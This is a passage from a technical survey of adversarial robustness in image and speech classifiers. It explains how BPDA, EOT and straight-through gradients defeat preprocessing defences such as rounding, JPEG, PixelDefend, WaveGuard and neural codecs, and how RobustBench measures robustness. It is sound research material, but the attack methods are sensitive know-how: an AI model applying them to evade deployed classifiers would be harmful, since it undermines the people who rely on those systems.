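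| Step | x | T(x) | Loss | True gradient | Straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.429 | −0.071 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.429 | −0.071 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.429 | −0.071 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.571 | 0.071 | 0 | 1 |

The first two steps have no visible effect, and the third moves the pixel past the 0.5 threshold. The rounded value then jumps by 0.143, about 4.6 times the budget.

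For a whole network f behind a preprocessing step g, the straight-through estimate at an input x̂ is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(\hat x)}.$$

When the preprocessing step g has an output close to its input, the attacker can run g on the forward pass, compute the network's gradient at g's output, and apply that gradient directly to the raw input. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) generalizes this method. It still runs g on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it can replace g with any differentiable function that behaves like it.

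For rounding, *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* uses a weighted average of the levels c₁ to c_k:

$$\tilde T(x) = \frac{\sum_t c_t\, e^{-\alpha|x-c_t|}}{\sum_t e^{-\alpha|x-c_t|}}.$$

As α grows, this function approaches the staircase. At x = 0.475 with eight levels, its slope is 1.08 for α = 10 but only 0.003 for α = 200, so a closer approximation isn't necessarily a more useful replacement.

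Athalye and colleagues found that the stand-in should be used only on the backward pass. When they used it in both directions, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and completely ineffective against another. They also warn that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack, because each step is slightly inaccurate.

How much rounding protects a classifier depends on the images. In scans of handwritten digits, nearly all pixels are close to black or white. When pixels are rounded to two levels, a perturbation of at most 0.3 cannot change the rounded value of any pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* proves that rounding gives real robustness on such images. In photographs, pixel values are spread over the whole range. If they are spread evenly and rounded to eight levels, 44% of them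 lie within 8/255 of a rounding threshold, and the attacker can choose which ones to push across it.

JPEG has the same problem because it rounds the coefficients of a cosine transform applied to small blocks of pixels. Attackers can use the straight-through estimator here too, or replace the rounding with a smooth function. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shin and Song bypassed the JPEG defence entirely by making JPEG differentiable.

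### Random steps

If the front end applies a random transformation t, a perturbation has to work for most values of t and not only for the one drawn during the attack. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore maximises the average loss. Its gradient is the average of the individual gradients, which the attacker estimates from n random draws at each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x))).$$

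Athalye and colleagues tested this on a defence by Xie and colleagues that enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Xie and colleagues had attacked a small fixed set of these combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had called an attack on many more computationally impossible. EOT needs only a sample of them at each step. It lowered accuracy to 0% with an L∞ budget of 0.031, even when success required the classifier to be wrong all ten times out of ten.

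Averaging gradients over random runs doesn't help when each run has a zero gradient. Suppose a defence adds uniform noise, one level wide, before rounding. Away from the ends of the range, the average output is x, which has a slope of 1. But each run has a slope of 0, so the average of the slopes is also 0. The attacker has to use a stand-in for rounding within each run and then average the gradients. As the example shows, the identity is a reasonable stand-in because rounding has an overall slope of 1.

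### Long loops

Backpropagating through a loop of 100 iterations multiplies the gradient by 100 Jacobians. If each one shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than 0.003% of it reaches the input, and if each one enlarges it by 10%, it grows nearly 14,000-fold.

PixelDefend, a 2018 defence, has a preprocessing step of this kind. The step, called purification, uses a generative model to search for the most probable image near the input, then passes that image to the classifier. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031 and dismissed attacks through the whole search loop as too difficult. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to lower that accuracy to 9%.

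The attacker can also change variables by writing the input as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the purifier g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then differentiate through h instead of the purifier's loop. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest image its generator can produce. They found adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged, but the actual search for the closest image was imperfect and altered them enough that the attack failed. BPDA did better, but succeeded on only 45% of images.

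This problem is much smaller for some purifiers because they run for so few steps. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) runs its diffusion-based purifiers for a single step by default, since longer runs degrade the speech more. An attacker can probably differentiate through one step directly.

### The image defences of 2017 and 2018

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50:

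- averaging predictions over 30 random crops;
- reducing the bit depth to three bits;
- JPEG compression at quality 75;
- keeping a random half of the pixels and rebuilding the smoothest image that fits them (total variation minimisation);
- rebuilding the image from 5 × 5 patches taken from a database of a million clean patches (quilting).

They argued that a strong defence should be random and impossible to differentiate, which favoured total variation minimisation and quilting. Their attacker knew the network's weights but didn't know that images were transformed before reaching the network. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained on transformed images, with perturbations averaging 6% of the image's L2 norm.

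| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.41 | 66.29 | 69.66 |
| FGSM | 49.52 | 31.37 | 39.55 |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.89 | 40.99 | 33.22 |
| DeepFool | 44.92 | 44.69 | 34.54 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 41.06 | 48.41 | 30.51 |

Guo and colleagues already found JPEG and bit-depth reduction weak in this setting.

Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the transformations. They used EOT for cropping, BPDA with the identity for bit depth and JPEG, and both methods together for total variation minimisation and quilting. On 1,000 ImageNet images and a different classifier (InceptionV3), the strongest defence fell to 0% accuracy, and every attack produced its randomly chosen target class. The perturbation was about 1% of the image's L2 norm, a sixth of the size in the table. The paper's text also gives it as a root-mean-square change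 of 0.05, but its results table lists 0.005, which matches 1% if the pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5.

Athalye and colleagues also ran their attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. Guo and colleagues had used 10 iterations for iterative FGSM, 5 for DeepFool and 100 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and Defense-GAN in part. The other two used adversarial training, and their robustness claims held. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, turns each pixel into a row of binary values, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, but BPDA lowered this to 30%. Adversarial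 training without the encoding kept about half of the images correct, so adding the encoding weakened the classifier.

### Signs of gradient masking

A tester can often detect masking without knowing its cause, because it produces results that a properly working attack could not. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack can do everything the single step does and more, so it must be getting stuck.
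- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has them. Adversarial examples copied from another network lowered thermometer encoding to 67% accuracy, when the gradient attack had left it at 80%.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't reach 100% success. With an unlimited budget, the attacker could replace the whole input with one from another class.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
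- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The third section's example of Square Attack succeeding where gradient attacks failed illustrates the second sign. These tests cannot prove that masking is absent, because an attack can behave consistently and still be weak. Some evaluators rule out the problem in advance. RobustBench, for example, restricts entries with zero gradients, random steps or optimisation loops.

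### WaveGuard

*WaveGuard* detects adversarial audio in speech recognition. It transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation g, and flags the recording if the two transcriptions differ too much. The transformation usually has little effect on the transcription of clean speech, but it tends to change an adversarial phrase substantially.

The 2021 study tested five transformations on 100 Common Voice recordings. Three are simple: resampling at a lower rate, quantising to six bits, and filtering. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. One converts it to a mel spectrogram and back. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), models each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 before it, keeps only the weights, and resynthesises the speech from noise. All five detected targeted attacks with at least 95% accuracy when the attacks were not designed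 to evade the detector.

The adaptive attack had to make both transcriptions match the target phrase τ:

$$\min_\delta\; \ell(x+\delta,\tau) + \ell(g(x+\delta),\tau), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon,$$

where ℓ is the CTC loss. The straight-through estimator was enough to defeat quantisation and filtering, but it failed on mel inversion and LPC. With LPC, the detector still caught every attack when the budget was 16,000 on a scale that ends at 32,768. A likely reason is that neither transformation returns a waveform close to the original. Griffin–Lim estimates new phases and LPC starts from noise, so a change to one sample of x says little about the same sample of g(x), even if the two recordings sound alike.

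WaveGuard therefore implemented differentiable versions of mel inversion, LPC and resampling, and used them only on the backward pass. The attack ran for 5,000 iterations and lowered the perturbation limit each time it succeeded. In the table, the perturbation is the mean L∞ norm in 16-bit steps. The detection score (AUC) is the probability that the detector rates an adversarial recording as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

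| Transformation | Starting budget | Perturbation | Target phrase after g (%) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 72 | 0.45 |
| Quantising | 500 | 215 | 81 | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 500 | 342 | 78 | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 31 | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 73 | 0.21 |

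The straight-through version of the attack failed completely against LPC, but a version with a better gradient defeated LPC using a perturbation less than a seventh as large. A tester who used only the straight-through version would have greatly overestimated the defence.

The remaining robustness is partly real, because mel inversion and LPC forced the attacker to use clearly audible perturbations, at least six times larger than those the other transformations required. But 2,461 and 2,167 are only the smallest perturbations that this attack found. The adaptive test also required an exact phrase in two transcriptions at once, which is difficult. An attacker who only wants a wrong transcription has more freedom, and the detectors were less accurate (83% to 92%) against an untargeted attack, even though that attack wasn't designed to evade them.

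### Neural audio codecs

A neural codec rounds whole vectors instead of single numbers. In residual vector quantisation, the encoder turns a stretch of sound into a vector r₁. The codec replaces r₁ with the nearest entry q₁ in a learned codebook, passes the remainder r₂ = r₁ − q₁ to a second codebook, and so on. The decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries. A small change to r₁ usually doesn't change which entries are chosen, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere.

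In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) placed three neural audio codecs in front of two speech recognisers and attacked these systems with perturbed LibriSpeech recordings. One attack was PGD on the recogniser alone. Another was BPDA with the identity, averaged over eight copies of the input with a little random noise added. The table gives word error rates in percent for Whisper's base model, with the conventional codecs MP3 and Opus included for comparison. Without a codec, both columns show ordinary PGD.

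| Codec | PGD, ε = 0.001 | BPDA, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46 | 76.78 |
| MP3 | 19.59 | 59.15 |
| Opus | 19.22 | 21.87 |
| EnCodec | 10.53 | 7.10 |
| Descript Audio Codec | 11.07 | 7.03 |
| Mimi | 8.94 | 7.04 |

For the neural codecs, the attacker who knew about the codec and had five times the budget did less damage than the attacker who ignored the codec. The attack seems to have failed, and Prescott and colleagues confirmed that BPDA had barely increased the loss it was optimizing. The difference is unlikely to be explained by the BPDA column covering only half as many recordings.

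Their third attack replaces the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all the entries e_j on the way to the gradient:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_\ell e^{-\|r-e_\ell\|^2/\tau}}.$$

The temperature τ falls from about 1 to 0.1 during the attack. If two entries have squared distances of 1.0 and 1.2 from r, the nearer one gets 55% of the weight at the start and 88% at the end. The final test always uses the real codec.

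The new attack caused far more errors than BPDA at ε = 0.005, particularly when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. Under plain PGD, a moderate number often seemed best, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the perturbation. That advantage largely disappeared under the new attack. Prescott and colleagues didn't tune the temperature schedule for each codec, so a stronger attack may exist.

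*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) perturbs the codec's latent code directly, as in the previous section. A codec preserves its own latent representation much better than it preserves small changes to a waveform, and the paper concludes that lossy compression is "better understood as an attack surface" than as a defence.

### Realistic image compression

The best recent case for compression as a defence comes from images. Räber and colleagues compared ordinary codecs with codecs trained for realism, which replace detail lost in compression, such as the texture of leaves, with plausible detail. They attacked each codec and classifier pair on ImageNet with PGD through the codec's own gradient. They also used several adaptive attacks, including BPDA with the identity and BPDA with a network trained to imitate the codec, on every codec except MRIC, which they attacked only with PGD.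 The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent under the most effective attack for each codec.

| Codec | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Hyperprior | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| HiFiC (realistic counterpart of Hyperprior) | 11.83 | 6.65 | 1.80 |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30 | 8.60 | 4.10 |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.50 | 21.18 | 7.98 |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.68 | 12.20 | 2.90 |
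| MRIC, high realism | 39.00 | 21.10 | 6.40 |

The more realistic codec gave higher accuracy in every pair. Räber and colleagues deny that gradient masking explains this. If the codec merely blocked the gradient, a network that imitates it should have supplied a usable gradient, but the more realistic codecs still had higher accuracy. Accuracy also falls steadily as the attack budget grows, as expected.

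However, PGD ran for only 10 iterations unless the paper states otherwise, and nearly all the attacks used cross-entropy as the loss. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations, because making each attack ten times slower doesn't make a defence more robust. They also recommend taking the best attack for each image. Räber and colleagues took the best attack for each codec, which gives a measured accuracy equal to or higher than choosing per image would.

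The table's figures are therefore upper limits on robust accuracy. They show that realistic codecs are harder to attack with little computation, but not whether these codecs force the attacker to use a larger perturbation, as mel inversion did against the strongest attack WaveGuard's developers could build. The work on audio codecs gives reason for caution, because the apparent robustness shrank once the attack used a stand-in that matched the codec's quantiser.

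## How is the robustness of image classifiers measured?

Räber and colleagues chose their own attacks and number of iterations, as most researchers testing a defence do, so their figures are hard to compare with anyone else's. *RobustBench* standardises these choices for ordinary image classifiers. It is a public leaderboard with a library of downloadable networks, and its maintainers normally run the test themselves instead of copying the accuracy from each network's paper.

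### Images, budgets and attack

The leaderboard uses three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 × 32 pixel colour images in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted the robust networks entered for each collection.

| Dataset | Test images | Norm | Budget ε | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
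| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | L∞ | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | L2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | L∞ | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | L∞ | 4/255 | 30 |

On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget of 0.5 is weaker than the L∞ budget of 8/255. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, changes each value by 2.3/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74.

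RobustBench tests every network with AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks described in the third section. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after all four. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) notes that researchers widely regard AutoAttack as the most reliable test.

The measured accuracy hardly depends on the attack's random choices. When *RobustBench* repeated the test with four random seeds on each of four networks, the standard deviation was at most 0.018 percentage points. One of these networks took 11.8 hours per run on a single graphics card. The sample of images affects the result more. At 60% accuracy, a test on 5,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points, although two networks tested on the same images can be compared more precisely.

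A robust accuracy figure can be interpreted only if the attack's perturbation budget is known, because accuracy falls sharply as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that small CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

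### Admissible defences and adaptive attacks

RobustBench accepts a network only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients are generally not zero. A network that rounds its input needs an attack such as BPDA, which the tester has to adapt to the particular defence.
- It always gives the same output for the same input. A random network can be right about an image on one run and wrong on the next, so robust accuracy would need a different definition.
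- It doesn't run an optimisation loop when classifying.

These conditions exclude many of the preprocessing defences in the previous section, including bit-depth reduction, random resizing and PixelDefend. Ordinary resizing, cropping and normalisation are allowed. The maintainers acknowledge that the conditions could discourage some research, but they preferred a reliable test to one open to every defence.

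AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of an admitted network, so the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy achieved by any known attack and ranks networks by it. AutoAttack's software gives a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. This happened with a defence described in the third section. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% when Square Attack was run 30 times instead of once, compared with the 52.4% reported in the defence's own paper.

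Adaptive attacks have also changed the order of the top-ranked networks. The table below shows robust accuracies at 8/255, in percent, from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard as of April 2026. Each row is a network built by adding a component to an existing robust network.

| Addition and base network | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Base network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
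| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |

Under AutoAttack, each of the three additions to the base network seemed to raise robust accuracy by one to five points. Under the best known attack, all three modified networks had lower robust accuracy than the base network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, which probably also removes gradients useful to an attack, and BPDA restored those gradients. Adversarial examples made for the base network were enough to break the network with the neural ODE block.

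### Where the budget applies

CIFAR images need no resizing, so the perturbation budget applies to the original pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, before normalisation. ImageNet networks differ in how they resize and crop images, and *RobustBench* treats these steps as a design choice, like the architecture. Each network keeps its own resizing, crop and input size, and the attack can change every value of the resized and cropped image by up to 4/255.

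Differences in picture size make the scores slightly less comparable, as *RobustBench* acknowledges. An attacker can change 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 picture and 442,368 in a 384 × 384 picture, with the same limit on the change to each value.

The rule also means that the attacker never has to account for the resizing step. With bilinear resizing, the best attack on the resized picture is at least as strong as the best one on the original photograph, for the reasons given in the fourth section. This doesn't hold exactly for bicubic resizing, which gives some pixels negative weights and can enlarge a change.

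Small differences in preprocessing affect accuracy even without an attack. *RobustBench* found that different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, or eight images out of 5,000. The maintainers suspected the resizing code and pinned the versions. Other researchers also keep each network's own preprocessing. For example, *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) evaluates its ImageNet networks with the resizing, crop and normalisation specified for their published weights.

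### The leading scores

The next table shows selected networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at an L∞ budget of 8/255, with accuracies in percent. In a name such as WideResNet-94-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic design.

| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
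| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | about 365 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 2024 | 79 | 300 million synthetic | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 267 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 2018 | 46 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | – | 36 | none | 94.78 | 0.00 |

The figure of 365 million is extrapolated from two shallower networks of the same width. RaWideResNet-70-16, which led in 2023 with 71.07%, is now fourth. According to Bunzel, the newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024.

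For the other three tests, Bunzel lists the networks with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. All of them use MeanSparse, so the last column gives AutoAttack's result for the same network without MeanSparse. Since BPDA removed MeanSparse's apparent advantage on CIFAR-10, the last column is probably the better measure of robustness.

| Test | Base network | Clean accuracy | With MeanSparse | Without |
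|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 42.67 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 | 59.56 |

Swin-L is a transformer with about 197 million parameters. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet is higher than the CIFAR-100 figure, even though ImageNet has ten times as many classes. But the perturbation budget for ImageNet is half as large, so the two results don't show which task is harder to defend.

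Robust networks also make more mistakes on clean images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average drop in accuracy of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 under L2, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the same one. With exact matches only, the drop on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points.

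### What raised the scores

Nearly all the leading networks use adversarial training. At each training step, an attack perturbs the images within the budget, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten PGD steps of size 2/255 for the inner maximisation. They estimate that ten steps make each training iteration use nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Their loss includes a term for clean images, to balance clean and robust accuracy.

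Much of the later improvement came from more and better training images. Several leaderboard entries use the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, but were trained on different data.

| Extra training images | Year | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.14 |
| Real photographs | 2020 | 65.87 |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 64.20 |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 66.10 |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 2023 | 70.69 |

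The training methods changed as well, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The last two rows still suggest that the quality of synthetic images can matter more than their number.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects more systematically. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked and clean test images:

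$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. B and E depend on image quality. The formula also predicted the loss accurately for two image sources that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

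Under the formula, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training samples (D) should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. By this standard, the 267-million-parameter network of 2023 was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ for the leading network, which trained on 500 million samples.

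The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. The exact limit is uncertain because the prediction extrapolates almost a billionfold beyond the largest training run, using results from one dataset and one family of networks. Even so, scaling alone looks impractical.

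### Images that people misread too

Part of the predicted limit may come from the test itself. RobustBench's budgets are meant to be small enough to leave the true class of every image unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their leading network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. The three researchers then labelled the original images.

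People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average over the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the limit the formula predicts. Under the same assumption, GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had apparently turned the image into a recognisable example of that class. In the rest, the original object was no longer clear.

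Removing the invalid images raises the leading network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, or 7,371 correct answers out of 9,273. The raters looked only at images that the network had misclassified, so removing some of them could only raise the score. Any invalid images among the 7,371 that it classified correctly still count as correct answers. The study was also small, and all three raters belonged to the team that had built the network. Its results are good reason to doubt that 100% is achievable at 8/255, but they give only a rough estimate of the highest possible score.

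### Upper bounds and certificates

Exact robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it is impractical for large networks, so RobustBench reports an upper bound. A score of 73.71% means AutoAttack found no successful perturbation for 73.71% of the images. A stronger attack might succeed on some of those images, as the MeanSparse results show.

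Certified robustness gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. In the three-input linear classifier from the third section, the true class leads by 0.3 and an L∞ perturbation can reduce that lead by at most 6ε, so the answer cannot change for any ε below 0.05. For a neural network, one method calculates the range of values that each layer could produce and passes that range to the next layer. The ranges usually become wider than the values that can actually occur, so the method fails to certify many robust images.

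Training a network for certification tightens the ranges. One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its exact robust accuracy lies between the two. It classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The leading network is far more accurate on clean images and under attack, but the leaderboard lists no certified accuracy for it.

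Both kinds of bound apply only to the stated norm and budget, and robustness to small pixel changes may not carry over to other changes. The *RobustBench* documentation gives an example using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained to resist L∞ attacks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which improves average accuracy across the full set of artificial corruptions, including noise and blur.

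## How is the robustness of speech and sound classifiers measured?

RobustBench can rank image classifiers because every network on a given leaderboard does the same task under the same perturbation limit. Audio networks do several tasks, and researchers score them and limit the perturbation in different ways.

### Tasks and scores

| Task | Typical dataset | Network's answer | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
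| Keyword recognition | Speech Commands, 105,829 one-second clips | One of 35 words | Accuracy |
| Environmental sound | ESC-50, 2,000 five-second clips | One of 50 sounds | Accuracy |
| Environmental sound | UrbanSound8K, 8,732 clips under four seconds | One of 10 sounds | Accuracy |
| Speaker identification | LibriSpeech | One of the known speakers | Accuracy |
| Speaker verification | Pairs of recordings | Same person or not | Two error rates |
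| Transcription | LibriSpeech, Common Voice | A text | Word error rate |

For tasks scored by accuracy, robust accuracy means the same as it does for images, but the test sets can be much smaller. A test on one of the five parts of ESC-50, for example, uses 400 clips. At 60% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the 5,000 ImageNet images on RobustBench.

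Speaker verification needs two error rates because the system can accept an impostor or reject the right person. An attacker may want either outcome, so a tester has to report a separate attack success rate for each.

### Word error rate is not the opposite of accuracy

For a transcription with S substituted, D deleted and I inserted words, and a correct text of N words, the word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

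Suppose the correct text is "turn off the light".

| Transcription | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| turn on the light | 1 substitution | 25% |
| turn of the lights | 2 substitutions | 50% |
| (nothing) | 4 deletions | 100% |
| please do not turn off the light now thanks | 5 insertions | 125% |

The first transcription has the lowest error rate but reverses the command, while the second is easy to understand. The last one contains all four correct words but has a higher error rate than an empty transcription. There is no limit on insertions, so the word error rate can exceed 100%, and subtracting it from 100% does not give an accuracy.

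Word error rate measures mistakes per word, whereas sentence accuracy is the share of sentences transcribed without a mistake. A recogniser that gets each word right 95% of the time, independently of the others, has a word error rate of about 5% but a sentence accuracy of only about 60% on ten-word sentences.

The averaging method can also change the error rate. If a one-word recording has three errors and a 19-word recording has none, pooling all the words gives 3/20, or 15%, but averaging the two recordings' error rates (300% and 0%) gives 150%.

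An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds when it makes the classifier's answer wrong. A transcript can be partly wrong, so a tester who wants an attack success rate for transcription has to choose an error threshold or require a particular phrase.

### How researchers set the budget

Many attacks on the waveform limit the change to each sample, as image attacks limit the change to each pixel. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) adapts this limit to each recording's loudness so that the SNR is at least 27 dB. Each sample can then change by at most r/22.4, where r is the recording's root-mean-square level (see the conversion in the third section). For r = 0.1, the limit is 0.0045. This rule is stricter than an SNR limit alone, which would let an attacker put the whole perturbation into a tenth of the samples and change each of them about 3.2 times as much.

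In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) leave the speech unchanged and add a short burst of sound before it. Their limit applies to the samples of that burst.

Other researchers set the budget on the spectrogram. *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal, 2020) limits the L2 norm of the change. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch et al., 2025) limits the L∞ norm of the change to log-mel values rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman et al., ICASSP 2026) presents an attack that multiplies each mel band by a constant factor.

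The table includes the waveform attacks from earlier sections.

| Study | Task | What the attacker changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescott and colleagues | Transcription | Waveform | L∞ of 0.001 or 0.005 |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues (PGD) | Words, sounds, speakers | Waveform | L∞ of 0.01 |
| Liao and colleagues (PGD) | Transcription | Waveform | L∞ of 0.02 |
| Nafez and colleagues | Transcription | Waveform | L∞ set from an SNR of 27 dB |
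| Wong and Shen | Transcription | Added sound, usually 0.64 seconds | L∞, often 0.005 |
| Alfonso Sallo and colleagues | Environmental sounds | Spectrogram | L2 of 3 |
| Heinrich and colleagues | Bird species | Standardised log-mel spectrogram | L∞ from 0.001 to 0.2 |
| Dettmer and colleagues | Words, sounds, instruments | Gain of each mel band | Factor within 1 ± ε, for ε up to 1 |

The fixed waveform limits alone differ by a factor of 20. For speech with r = 0.1, a limit of 0.001 keeps the SNR at 40 dB or above, while 0.02 allows it to fall to 14 dB. The spectrogram limits are in other units and don't determine how much a recording changes.

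Only two studies in the table, Prescott et al. and Wong and Shen, share a task, norm and limit, but the attacker alters the speech itself in one and adds a sound in the other. None of the studies tests its networks on a common leaderboard. Robustness figures from different audio papers therefore can't be ranked the way RobustBench ranks image classifiers.

### What attacks do to Whisper

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is the closest thing to a common test model. It comes in several sizes and takes a log-mel spectrogram as input. The table gives word error rates in percent for undefended versions.

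| Study | Version and speech | Budget | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
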